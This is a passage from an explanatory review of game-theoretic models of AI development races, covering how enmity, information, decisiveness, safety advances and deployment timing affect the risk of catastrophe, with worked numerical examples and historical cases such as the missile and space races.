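- When the result does change, the team gets s instead of (1 − e)s, a gain of es. The expected gain is therefore ε × es/µ.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n. In that case, the cut only adds ε to the chance of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n.

The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, es/µ = 1/n, which gives

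s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, every team chooses full safety. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both chose full safety.

The gain from cutting corners, es/µ, is larger when the other teams are careful. Winning is worth more when the AI is likely to be safe, so each team has more reason to try to beat the others. If every team starts at full safety, each has an incentive to reduce its own safety slightly, and that incentive weakens as safety falls. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a ratchet that stops at the equilibrium.

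### When teams know where they stand

Now let each team know its own capability but not the others'. In equilibrium, a team with capability c chooses

s = c/(en − e + 1),

or full safety if this is more than 1. With two teams and e = 1, safety is half of capability. Weak teams take the biggest risks because a team pays for its recklessness only if it wins, and a weak team seldom does. The most capable team still always wins.

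If every team knows every team's capability, the outcome depends on the best team's lead over the runner-up, d. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must accept safety below s − d, so winning is worth less than s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore stays back as long as s is no more than d/e, and the leader chooses safety of d/e, or full safety if d is at least e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster to stay ahead.

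The overall risk of disaster is the average risk across all the capabilities the teams might have. In the table, k stands for en − e + 1.

| What teams know | Risk if µ is low | Risk if µ is high |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Their own | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k), if µ < k | kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), if µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

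For two teams, the formulas give these risks:

| Enmity e | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 1 | 6 | 0% | 4% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

In every row, the outcome is safest when teams know nothing. A team with information can cut corners when doing so most improves its chance of winning. A team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety for every situation, including those where it would have won anyway.

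Armstrong and colleagues conclude that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, but they acknowledge an exception, which appears in the last two rows. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 42 per cent when every team's capability is public and 56 per cent when each team knows only its own.

Private information is dangerous when every team is weak, because the winner is then a weak team that took a big risk, while public information is dangerous when the top two teams are close. As µ rises, the chance that two teams are both weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close. Doubling µ from 3 to 6 with e = 1 therefore cuts the risk to a quarter under private information, but only to about half under public information.

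Low enmity favours public information. If e is 0.1, a leader needs a visible lead of only 0.1 to be completely safe. Under private information, a fairly capable team still cuts corners, partly because it wants to keep out weaker teams that would be even less careful. For two teams and µ of at least 1 + e, public information is the riskier of the two only when

µ > ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e).

This threshold is about 1.7 for e = 0.5 and 4.1 for e = 0.1. So even in the model known as a warning against information, two developers who fear disaster much more than losing are often better off knowing each other's capabilities.

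### Enmity and the number of rivals

Reducing enmity (e) always lowers the risk. With five teams, µ = 1 and no information, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent at e = 1, 60 per cent at e = 0.5 and zero at e = 0.2. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives two reasons why enmity might be high. The states may already be rivals. For example, the United States would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. Or the technology may shift power so much that losing the race is dangerous, which is not true of a slightly better fighter jet.

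Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise to share the winner's profits and shows that this would work in the same way. Developers have less control over µ, which depends mostly on the technology, but they could favour lines of research where taking risks brings little advantage.

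More competitors usually raise the risk. With e = 1 and µ = 3, going from two teams to five raises it from 0 to 40 per cent with no information, from 15 to 50 per cent with private information, and from 30 to 54 per cent with public information. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being careless, while the gain from overtaking the best rival is as large as before.

The exception is that more teams can reduce the risk when information is private and µ is high, because only weak teams then take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With enmity e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. At µ = 1, five teams are more dangerous, with a risk of 72 per cent compared with 56 per cent for two. The risks are equal, at about 5 per cent, when µ is about 3.8, so at this level of enmity extra teams help only in races that are already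 fairly safe. Armstrong and colleagues add that splitting up a team would help only if its former members forgot each other's capabilities.

Newer models reach the same conclusion in other ways. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry in which each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Firms may even race when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

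In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) lets each lab decide how much of its computing power to spend on making its systems more capable. Going slower gives safety researchers more time before the most dangerous systems arrive. Gan spreads a fixed total risk across the labs, so with three labs, each one's speed affects only a third of it. Adding a lab reduces that share and gives each lab another rival to take business from. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five.

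These percentages depend on the inputs Gan chose and are not forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set how much an early arrival matters so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability. The risk levels off at four labs only because they have reached the model's limit of 95 per cent of computing power on capability, with the rest reserved for safety. In another version, Gan gives every lab its own fixed amount of risk, so that a new lab adds to the total. Each lab may then slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five.

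All these models treat safety as something that only slows a developer down. If customers or partners reward safety, competition could instead lead developers to invest more in it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds this effect in a model of firms that build on a common AI provider. But competition also cuts the profits that pay for the investment, so total spending on safety can still fall. The incentive is also weaker for the harms that the race models are about, because customers can't respond to losing control of a superintelligence by switching suppliers, as they can when a product keeps failing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies also have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

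### When luck can decide the winner

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption. Their model has two states, each with a performance equal to its capability minus its safety, as before. A state's chance of winning follows the formula from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, with m in place of 1/σ:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)),

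where the lead is its performance minus its rival's, and is negative if it is behind. The number m is the decisiveness of the race, which measures how much a lead in performance counts compared with luck. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning at m = 1, 65 per cent at m = 6 and 88 per cent at m = 20. The earlier value of σ = 0.1 corresponds to m = 10. As m goes to infinity, the better performer always wins and the 2013 model returns.

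Decisiveness, m, matters most when two states know that they are equally capable. Suppose both choose safety s and one cuts it by ε. Its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth es. It loses ε/2 from the cut, because its own safety matters only if it wins, and it has an even chance of winning. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = 2/(me), or full safety if that is more than 1. With e = 0.9, each state chooses s = 0.22 when m is 10, 0.44 when m is 5, and full safety when m is about 2 or less. In the 2013 model, two equal teams that know each other's capability take no precautions.

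Revealing capabilities therefore has two opposing effects. The states may find that they are far apart, so the laggard has little hope of catching up and the leader can be careful. Or they may find that they are close, and both cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the danger from close races falls quickly as luck becomes more important, because a small cut in safety no longer gives much of an advantage. The danger under private information falls more slowly because it comes mainly from weak states that gamble without knowing how far behind they are, and a little more luck does not change their choices much.

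Their main example has e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44. For these values, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent, whether information is private or public. Once luck plays a part, public information is riskier than private information when m is above 6 and less risky when m is below 6.

The disagreement with the 2013 model is therefore narrow. Both models find that it is safest when states know nothing, even about themselves. They differ on whether public information is worse than private information when enmity is high. In the 2013 model, public information is never better at maximum enmity, and it is worse once µ is greater than 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it can be better if the race is not very decisive. The results differ because the 2013 model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Armstrong and colleagues had said that their conclusions depended on the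 results persisting in more realistic models, and this one did not fully persist.

Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise their result as public information being safer except when decisiveness is high. But with e = 0.5 and µ = 1, public information is safer even in a perfectly decisive race, as the earlier table shows. Whether openness would help therefore depends on enmity and µ as well as m, and nobody has measured any of them for AI.

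When information is private or absent, more decisive races are also always more dangerous overall, unless the risk is zero to begin with. The same is mostly true when information is public, though in simulations the risk falls slightly as decisiveness, m, rises above about 20. Gan finds a similar effect in the model of labs, where halving the influence of arrival dates on who wins lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent, and doubling it raises the chance to 81 per cent.

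Emery-Xu and colleagues also allow the loser's carelessness to cause a disaster, for example during a failed test. This makes the race more dangerous, because each state's precautions now do less to protect it. In a fully decisive race with no information, e = 1 and µ = 1, the states choose s = 0.5 if only the winner's safety counts and s = 0.25 if both states' safety counts equally, which raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 75 per cent.

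### Missiles, satellites and the atomic bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with four historical cases:

| | Rivals close | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | US–Soviet missile race: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile race is meant to show the danger of secrecy. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build more missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. The space race is meant to show the danger of openness between close rivals. The Soviet Union openly launched Sputnik in October 1957,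 and the United States rushed its own satellite into orbit four months later.

The missile case is weaker evidence than it looks. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, mostly after it knew it was ahead, so ignorance cannot explain most of the build-up. The Americans were also wrong about the Soviet arsenal because Khrushchev had lied about it, whereas states in the model are uncertain but never deceived. These cases are mostly evidence of how fast states built things, and only indirectly of how much safety they gave up.

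The atomic bomb is their example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed so much that the United States could forecast when it would have a bomb. Spending on the Manhattan Project rose to 0.4 per cent of American output by 1944. The project went ahead with its first test although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, which his colleagues had calculated was improbable. This fits the model, but the United States also entered the war in December 1941, so enmity and decisiveness rose together. We therefore cannot tell from this case which of them made the scientists less cautious.

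### Would a faster, more open race be safer?

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents differing views on whether speed is dangerous. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues, without a formal model, that the greatest danger is the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives. States that cannot tell what a rival has or intends assume the worst, as in Jervis's security dilemma. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled into crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, a faster race would shorten the uncertainty, provided that states could follow each other's progress, and AGI itself could then help governments predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

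Kreps assumes only that the main governments and companies can see things like test results and the scale of training, while the designs and data stay secret. She suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and watching energy use to make this possible. She concedes that transparency is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that opens up while its rival hides may be at a disadvantage. She answers that states could open up in small, verifiable steps.

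The race models don't directly contradict Kreps, because they are about a different disaster. She is worried about a war that begins with a misunderstanding. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, nobody can start a war, and the disaster is an accident caused by poor precautions. More openness could make war less likely while making an accident more likely.

The models support only part of Kreps's case about accidents. Openness helps if the rivals are far apart, if luck matters a lot or if both sides fear disaster much more than defeat. But Kreps wants speed as well as openness. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states probably see a race as more decisive when they expect rapid progress. A fast race between close rivals who can see each other's progress would then combine the conditions that make public information most dangerous in their model. The models also don't support speed itself,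 since a developer in them goes faster only by giving up safety.

Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, makes this objection in his chapter. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. Outside testers used to get months with some new models, but by 2025 they typically got a few days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better testing procedures explain some of the change. But he argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more known problems before release, and he points to several recent releases where they had not.

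Kreps and Brundage also expect very different timelines. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period of uncertainty that faster development could shorten. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, going faster would shorten the uncertainty only a little, and the loss of safety is harder to justify.

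What rivals reveal also matters. Armstrong and Emery-Xu each model the effect of developers learning how capable their rivals are. Neither model lets a developer see how carefully a rival is behaving and respond, the kind of transparency that sustained restraint in the repeated RAND game. Current developers reveal only part of even their capabilities, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that hidden internal systems make it harder for firms to sustain a slowdown.

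Kreps welcomes openly released models because they give everyone a shared technical baseline, and hopes for a race that is both open and fast. Gan studies the extreme case, in which every lab publishes all its capability research immediately, and finds that openness reduces risk by slowing the race. No lab can get ahead, and each lab's research speeds up all the others and adds to a risk that they all share. The labs therefore slow to the pace they would have chosen together, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent. The real benefit would be smaller, because labs would publish late, keep some research private and give their findings to foreign competitors too.

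## Deploying now or waiting for a safer version

Developers learn as they work, so a system that is dangerous today may be much safer in a few years. A state that waits can deploy the safer system, but its rival may deploy first. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model this choice for two states whose knowledge grows by chance. They find that safety research can make a race more dangerous, and that a race with a clear leader can be riskier than a close one. Tan later uses investment theory to argue that the size of the potential disaster does not affect when states deploy in such a race.

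### Two states that learn

In the model of Stafford and colleagues, two states each have knowledge at level 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's level. In every period, each state either waits or deploys a version of the technology, and the version's capability cannot exceed the state's knowledge. A state at level 2 can therefore deploy the strongest version its knowledge allows or a weaker one that it understands better. President Eisenhower faced a similar choice when he let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without asking him. This made the defence faster but an accidental war more likely.

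An attempt to deploy can win the race, cause a disaster or have no effect. The chance of disaster is δ₀ for the strongest version a state can build and a smaller δ₁ for a version one level below. The chance that an attempt has no effect is f₁ at capability 1 and a smaller f₂ at capability 2. If both states deploy, the more capable version goes first, or a coin toss decides the order if the versions are equally capable. The other state gets its turn only if the first attempt has no effect.

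If nobody has won or caused a disaster by the end of the period, each state below level 3 moves up a level with probability α. A state at level 3 can deploy with no risk and is certain to win if its rival is still below that level. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity. Both get −1 if there is a disaster. Waiting does not in itself lower a state's payoff, so the only reason to deploy before level 3 is what the rival might do in the meantime.

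### How safer technology can raise the risk

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a technology has become safer. For a small example, put both states at level 2, set enmity at 0.3, and suppose that they learn so slowly that the race will almost certainly end before either reaches level 3. Each attempt has these chances:

| Version | Disaster | Win | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
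| Weaker (capability 1) | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Strong (capability 2) | 23% | 72% | 5% |

If both states use the weaker version, the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster (of every 50 attempts that end the race, 5 cause a disaster), and each state has a 45 per cent chance of losing. Each state's payoff is −0.10 − (0.45 × 0.3) = −0.235. A state that switches to the strong version goes first and usually ends the race at once. It hardly ever loses, but the chance of disaster rises to 23 per cent and its payoff falls to about −0.245, so neither state switches.

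Suppose researchers make the strong version a little safer, cutting its risk from 23 to 21 per cent. Switching would then give about −0.225, which is better than −0.235, so both states switch. The total risk of disaster rises from 10 to 22 per cent, and both states are worse off than before the improvement.

The same calculation for other values shows how much depends on enmity:

| Risk of the strong version | Total risk when e = 0.3 | Total risk when e = 0.6 |
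|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 23% | 10% | 24% |
| 21% | 22% | 22% |
| 9% | 9% | 9% |

The improvement from 23 to 21 per cent makes the race more dangerous between the milder rivals but safer between the more hostile ones, who were already using the strong version. Between the milder rivals, research must cut the strong version's risk below 9.5 per cent to make the race safer than it was at the start. Lower enmity never raises the risk. If e is 0.2 or less in this example, both states can wait for level 3, and there is no risk.

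Stafford and colleagues prove that total risk behaves this way for tied states if the weaker version is safe enough and its chance of not working, f₁, is in a middle range. A weaker version that hardly ever worked would be no substitute for the strong one, and few states would be tempted to switch if it worked nearly as well. Their calculations give the same pattern when one state starts ahead. With e = 0.3 and α = 0.25, both states always deploy their strongest version if its risk is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent the laggard can stay out, and above 20 per cent the leader can wait as well.

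These results describe the safest equilibrium, and a race may have others. In the example with e = 0.3 and a risk of 23 per cent, both states using the strong version is also an equilibrium, because a state that held back alone would nearly always see its rival win or cause a disaster first. The risk in that equilibrium is 24 per cent, and the safety improvement would lower it to 22 per cent. Risk compensation is therefore a danger mainly where states are already showing restraint. The jump is also unusually sharp because the states have only two versions to choose from.

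Fully autonomous weapons are the most plausible case that Stafford and colleagues give. Major powers had so far held back from fielding them, for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. A partial improvement in safety could persuade governments to deploy them while substantial risks remained. The web page for the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a similar situation for general AI. A breakthrough makes it cheap to align many, but not all, AI systems with human values, and every company and government learns of it. Developers who had been holding back might then go ahead.

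Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a small safety advance until they can reduce the risk substantially, or make a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. They do not conclude that safety research is harmful. Their advice is hard to follow, because a researcher would need to know how close governments are to switching. In the example, the improvement does harm only if the strong version's initial risk was above 22 per cent, and nobody can currently measure the risk of an advanced AI system that precisely.

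### The laggard that gambles

A laggard can be more dangerous than an equal rival because its strongest version is only as capable as the leader's weaker one, and the laggard understands that version less well. Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, again with slow learning, and e = 0.9, δ₀ = 0.11, δ₁ = 0.01, f₁ = 0.86 and f₂ = 0.75. The leader does best with its weaker version, which has a 13 per cent chance of winning and a 1 per cent chance of disaster on each attempt. The laggard's only version has a 3 per cent chance of winning and an 11 per cent chance of disaster.

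The laggard's gamble looks absurd, but it pays. If the laggard stays out, the leader wins 93 per cent of the time, and for the laggard that is nearly as bad as a disaster. If both states deploy, each is equally likely to make the attempt that ends the race. When the laggard's attempt replaces one by the leader, the chance of disaster rises by 10 percentage points, but the chance that the leader wins falls by 13. The laggard therefore gambles if

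e(1 − f₁ − δ₁) > δ₀ − δ₁,

which here means that e must be greater than 0.77.

With e = 0.9, the total risk of disaster is 43 per cent while the laggard is behind. If the laggard catches up, both states use the weaker version safely enough that the total risk falls to 7 per cent. With e = 0.7, the laggard stays out until it catches up. The total risk is then about 7 per cent both before and after it catches up, though slightly higher when the states are tied.

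Even when enmity is high, the laggard enters only if it has a real chance of winning. If f₁ were 0.88, the laggard's chance of winning on each attempt would be 1 per cent instead of 3. It would then stay out even at e = 0.9, and the total risk would be about 8 per cent. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who gives up when far behind but, when slightly closer, knows that cutting a corner could still win the race.

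The formal result also requires that a version with a level of knowledge to spare carry little risk, that the strongest version carry an intermediate risk, and that learning be either slow enough or fast enough. Under these conditions, a tie is safer than a gap if and only if e(1 − f₁) is above a threshold. Below the threshold, a gap is safer, and when e(1 − f₁) is no more than 2δ₁, both states wait for level 3 and there is no risk. Numerical examples give similar results when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, when even level 3 carries some risk, and when there are three states.

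Other countries could in principle reduce the danger from a gap by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues prefer reducing enmity, because helping a laggard that is too weak to gamble could make it just strong enough to try. A leak could have the same effect. This danger is missing from the earlier case for openness, where learning about a rival's capability never changes that capability.

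*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development and faster, unsafe development that put only their own winnings at risk. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often. This only weakly supports the laggard result, because the analysis was exploratory and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only some versions of it. The clearest pattern was that players took risks after their opponent had done so, which suggests that a risk-taking laggard could also make the leader less careful.

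### Waiting as an option

Economists usually value waiting by treating the chance to invest now or later as an option, much like the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Investing uses the option up. In an example by the economist Jinhua Zhao, a project costs $84 and will earn either $5 or $15 a year for ever, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a firm that invests now gains $16 on average after the project's cost. A firm that waits a year to learn what the project will earn, and invests only if it is $15, gains $30 on average in today's money. Waiting has value because the payoff is uncertain, the firm learns by delaying, and it could not get its money back after investing. McDonald and Siegel found that under reasonable assumptions it can be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

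A rival reduces the value of waiting. If there is more than a 47 per cent chance that someone else will take Zhao's project during the year, the firm should invest immediately. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, applies this reasoning to AGI. Under option theory, great uncertainty should make investors patient, yet the United States and China are speeding up. Tan explains this with an argument also used in the case for racing, that a disaster both sides would share does not affect either side's decision.

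The first state to deploy AGI is the leader in Tan's model, and the other is the follower. The model has five quantities:

- V is the value of AGI that works safely, which fluctuates over time around a trend.
- I is the cost of deploying it.
- π is the probability that it is safe, which rises towards 1 with time spent on safety research.
- D is the harm that a disaster does to each state. (In the repeated RAND game, D was a return from ordinary progress.)
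- S is the share of the value that goes to the follower, which Tan expects to be close to zero.

The payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected harm from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. A state that compares leading with following can therefore ignore it, and leading is better once V exceeds

I/((1 − 2S)π).

This is the preemption threshold, and it does not contain D. A state with no rival would also consider not deploying at all, which is worth zero. It would deploy only if V exceeded

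(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π),

which Tan calls the survival threshold. The "suicide region" lies between the two thresholds. There, states deploy although they expect to lose by it.

Suppose that I = 10, π = 0.8, S = 0 and D = 100. The preemption threshold is 12.5 and the survival threshold is 37.5. If V is 20, the leader expects −14 and the follower expects −20, so each state would rather lead. If D is 1,000 instead, the survival threshold rises to 262.5, but the preemption threshold is still 12.5.

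Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race by itself. It might convince both states that D is larger than they had thought, but D does not affect when they deploy.

### The comparison with a nuclear standoff

Tan contrasts this with a state that is considering a nuclear first strike. In this case π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, V is the value of a successful strike, I is its cost, and D is the harm from retaliation if the strike fails. If the state waits, it survives and gets roughly zero. It therefore strikes only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is greater than zero, so the threshold is

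V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

This threshold rises if retaliation is more destructive or the chance of disarming the enemy is lower. With the numbers above, it is 37.5 when D is 100 and 262.5 when D is 1,000. This is how nuclear deterrence works in the model. Tan argues that an AGI race has no such deterrent, because a state that holds back suffers the disaster anyway.

The formula is the same as the survival threshold with S = 0. The two cases differ only in what Tan assumes will happen to a state that waits. The nuclear state expects its enemy to hold back, while the AGI state expects its rival to deploy. If a nuclear state were sure that its enemy was about to strike, waiting would no longer be worth zero, and its threshold for striking would fall. A state that trusted its rival not to deploy AGI would use the higher threshold.

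### If the rival might also wait

To test Tan's assumption, let r be the probability that the rival deploys if the state waits, and suppose that the state gets zero if neither deploys. With S = 0, the threshold becomes

(I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D)/π.

For I = 10 and π = 0.8, this gives:

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Threshold when D = 100 | Threshold when D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
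| 90% | 15 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 137.5 |
| 0% | 37.5 | 262.5 |

The size of the disaster matters in every row except the top one. If there is even a 10 per cent chance that the rival will wait, a disaster of 1,000 triples the threshold. When V is 20 and D is 100, a state should wait if it thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that its rival will wait too. The suicide region then resembles the coordination game, since each state wants to do whatever the other does. A warning shot could also slow this race, because a larger D now matters.

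Even a rival that is certain to deploy may do so later, with a safer system. If π is 0.8 today but would be 0.84 when the rival deployed, the threshold rises from 12.5 to 17.5 if D = 100, and to 62.5 if D = 1,000. Tan uses the same formula for the opposite case, in which a state believes that its own system is safer than its rival's. Two rivals can't both be right about this, but a larger D makes any state that believes it deploy sooner, because the state thinks it is preventing the deployment of a less safe system.

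The length of the delay matters too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models a developer that holds back a powerful AI system from public release while others prepare defences against its misuse. If defences arrive at an average rate μ, an adversary finds a substitute at rate λ, and the developer waits for a time T, the chance that the defences come first and in time is

(μ/(μ + λ)) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T)),

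where e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. Suppose that defences take a year on average and the developer waits a year. The chance is 57 per cent if a substitute takes four years on average, but only 20 per cent if it takes three months. Waiting can therefore reduce the danger even when a rival will certainly catch up, provided that it doesn't catch up too quickly.

Safety also depends on what a state does while it waits. Tan assumes that safety improves with time, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a model by Joe Carlsmith in which an AI system is safe only if safety research has kept ahead of the most capable system its developer has built. A developer that delays release but keeps building stronger systems may therefore gain no safety.

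Some developers have said they would wait if others did. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause, and he answered, "I think so." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Amodei agreed this would be better but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

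Tan's model helps to explain why waiting is hard. If V stays at 20 and D at 100 while safety research raises π, deploying becomes worthwhile in its own right when π reaches about 0.92. Both states know that one of them will deploy then, leaving the other with about −8. Each would rather deploy just before that moment, which gives only slightly less than zero. But its rival can work this out too, and would deploy earlier still. This reasoning stops only when leading is no better than following, which happens at π = I/V = 0.5. One state then deploys with a 50 per cent chance of disaster, although both would have preferred to wait. The rival's deployment, which Tan assumes will happen anyway, is therefore partly a result of the race itself, and a promise to wait would not be enough to prevent it.

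The same kind of backward reasoning leads firms to hold back in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where two firms earn profits continuously and the danger comes from pushing the technology further. Once the risk reaches a certain level, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past that level, but if they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. Stopping is permanent in that model, whereas firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can slow down and resume. Firms in both models can respond to what their rivals do, but in Tan's model the first deployment ends the race, so a state that waits can respond only if it sees the deployment coming and can stop it, for example by sabotage.

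## When two profit-seeking firms slow down together

AI companies compete over one product after another, so each can see what its rival releases and change its own pace in response. Economists have modelled races of this kind since the 1970s, mostly to find out whether competition produces too much research or too little.

### Races for a patent

In 1979 the economist Glenn Loury modelled firms racing for one patent. Each firm invests once, at the start, and the amount sets its chance of making the discovery in any year. The first to succeed takes the whole prize. Suppose the prize is worth $100 million, the interest rate is 10 per cent, and one laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of success each year. A firm with no rival can expect $50 million in today's money. If a second firm builds an identical laboratory, the discovery comes sooner and the two can expect $67 million between them, or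 $33 million each. The second firm will therefore build whenever its laboratory costs less than $33 million, even though it adds only $17 million to the total and takes the rest from its rival's expected winnings.

This is why Loury found that rivals tend to spend more on research than would be best for society. In 1980, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz studied how the number of competitors affects the speed of research, and they also found that competition could make it too fast.

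In later models, firms can watch each other. Suppose two firms each need ten more steps, every step costs money, and neither can take more than one step a month. If one firm gets a step ahead and will clearly keep going, the other would pay for all its remaining steps and win nothing, so it gives up at once. The leader can then slow down. Drew Fudenberg and three colleagues showed in 1983 that even a small lead can make a rival give up, but that the race continues if the laggard has some chance of leaping ahead. Christopher Harris and John Vickers found in 1985 and 1987 that laggards tend to cut their effort and that firms try hardest when they are close to each other.

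In these models, a firm that goes too fast wastes money. If research can cause a disaster that ruins the whole industry, a fast firm also endangers its rival's profits. Gan splits the obstacle to slowing down into three parts: impatience, the risk that falls on other labs, and competition for business. A patent race involves impatience and competition but no shared risk. Shared risk makes going fast more harmful, but it also gives a leader a new reason to hold back. The leader in a patent race slows down once its rival has given up, whereas a leader whose own progress creates the danger may want to slow down even while its rival is catching up.

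### A race with no finish line

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (September 2026), models two firms that earn profits continuously. At every moment each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g whatever the firms do. Since g is less than 1, a firm that keeps racing will eventually pass the threshold.

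There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster occurs at a rate of λ per year and permanently ends both firms' profits. The rate may rise with the distance above the threshold. Because the risk depends on how far ahead of safety the best system is, a firm that pauses above the threshold stays in danger until safety catches up.

Before any disaster, a firm's profit is

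exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where α is greater than β and both are positive. Each firm discounts future profits at a rate r. (Some of these letters stood for other things in earlier models.) For an example, take α = 0.10, β = 0.06, r = 0.06 and g = 0.5. A year of racing then raises a firm's own profit by about 10 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 6 per cent. If both race, both firms' profits grow at 4 per cent a year, and if both move at the speed of safety, they grow at 2 per cent. Development itself costs nothing, so a laggard never has a reason to give up, as it would in a patent race.

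Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing strategy, in which a firm always goes at full speed, with a pacing strategy, in which its speed depends on its position relative to the other firm and the threshold. Under pacing, two firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move along with it at speed g. If they are already above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, unless it is so far behind that waiting would cost too much. If one firm is ahead, the laggard races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to stop and wait.

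### When both firms gain by slowing

Start with two level firms on the threshold, and let λ be the same at every distance above it. A profit that grows at a constant rate for ever is worth 1 divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate, for each dollar the firm earns today. A constant risk of losing everything works like extra discounting. The values are therefore

both race: 1/(r − α + β + λ)
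both pace: 1/(r − g(α − β)).

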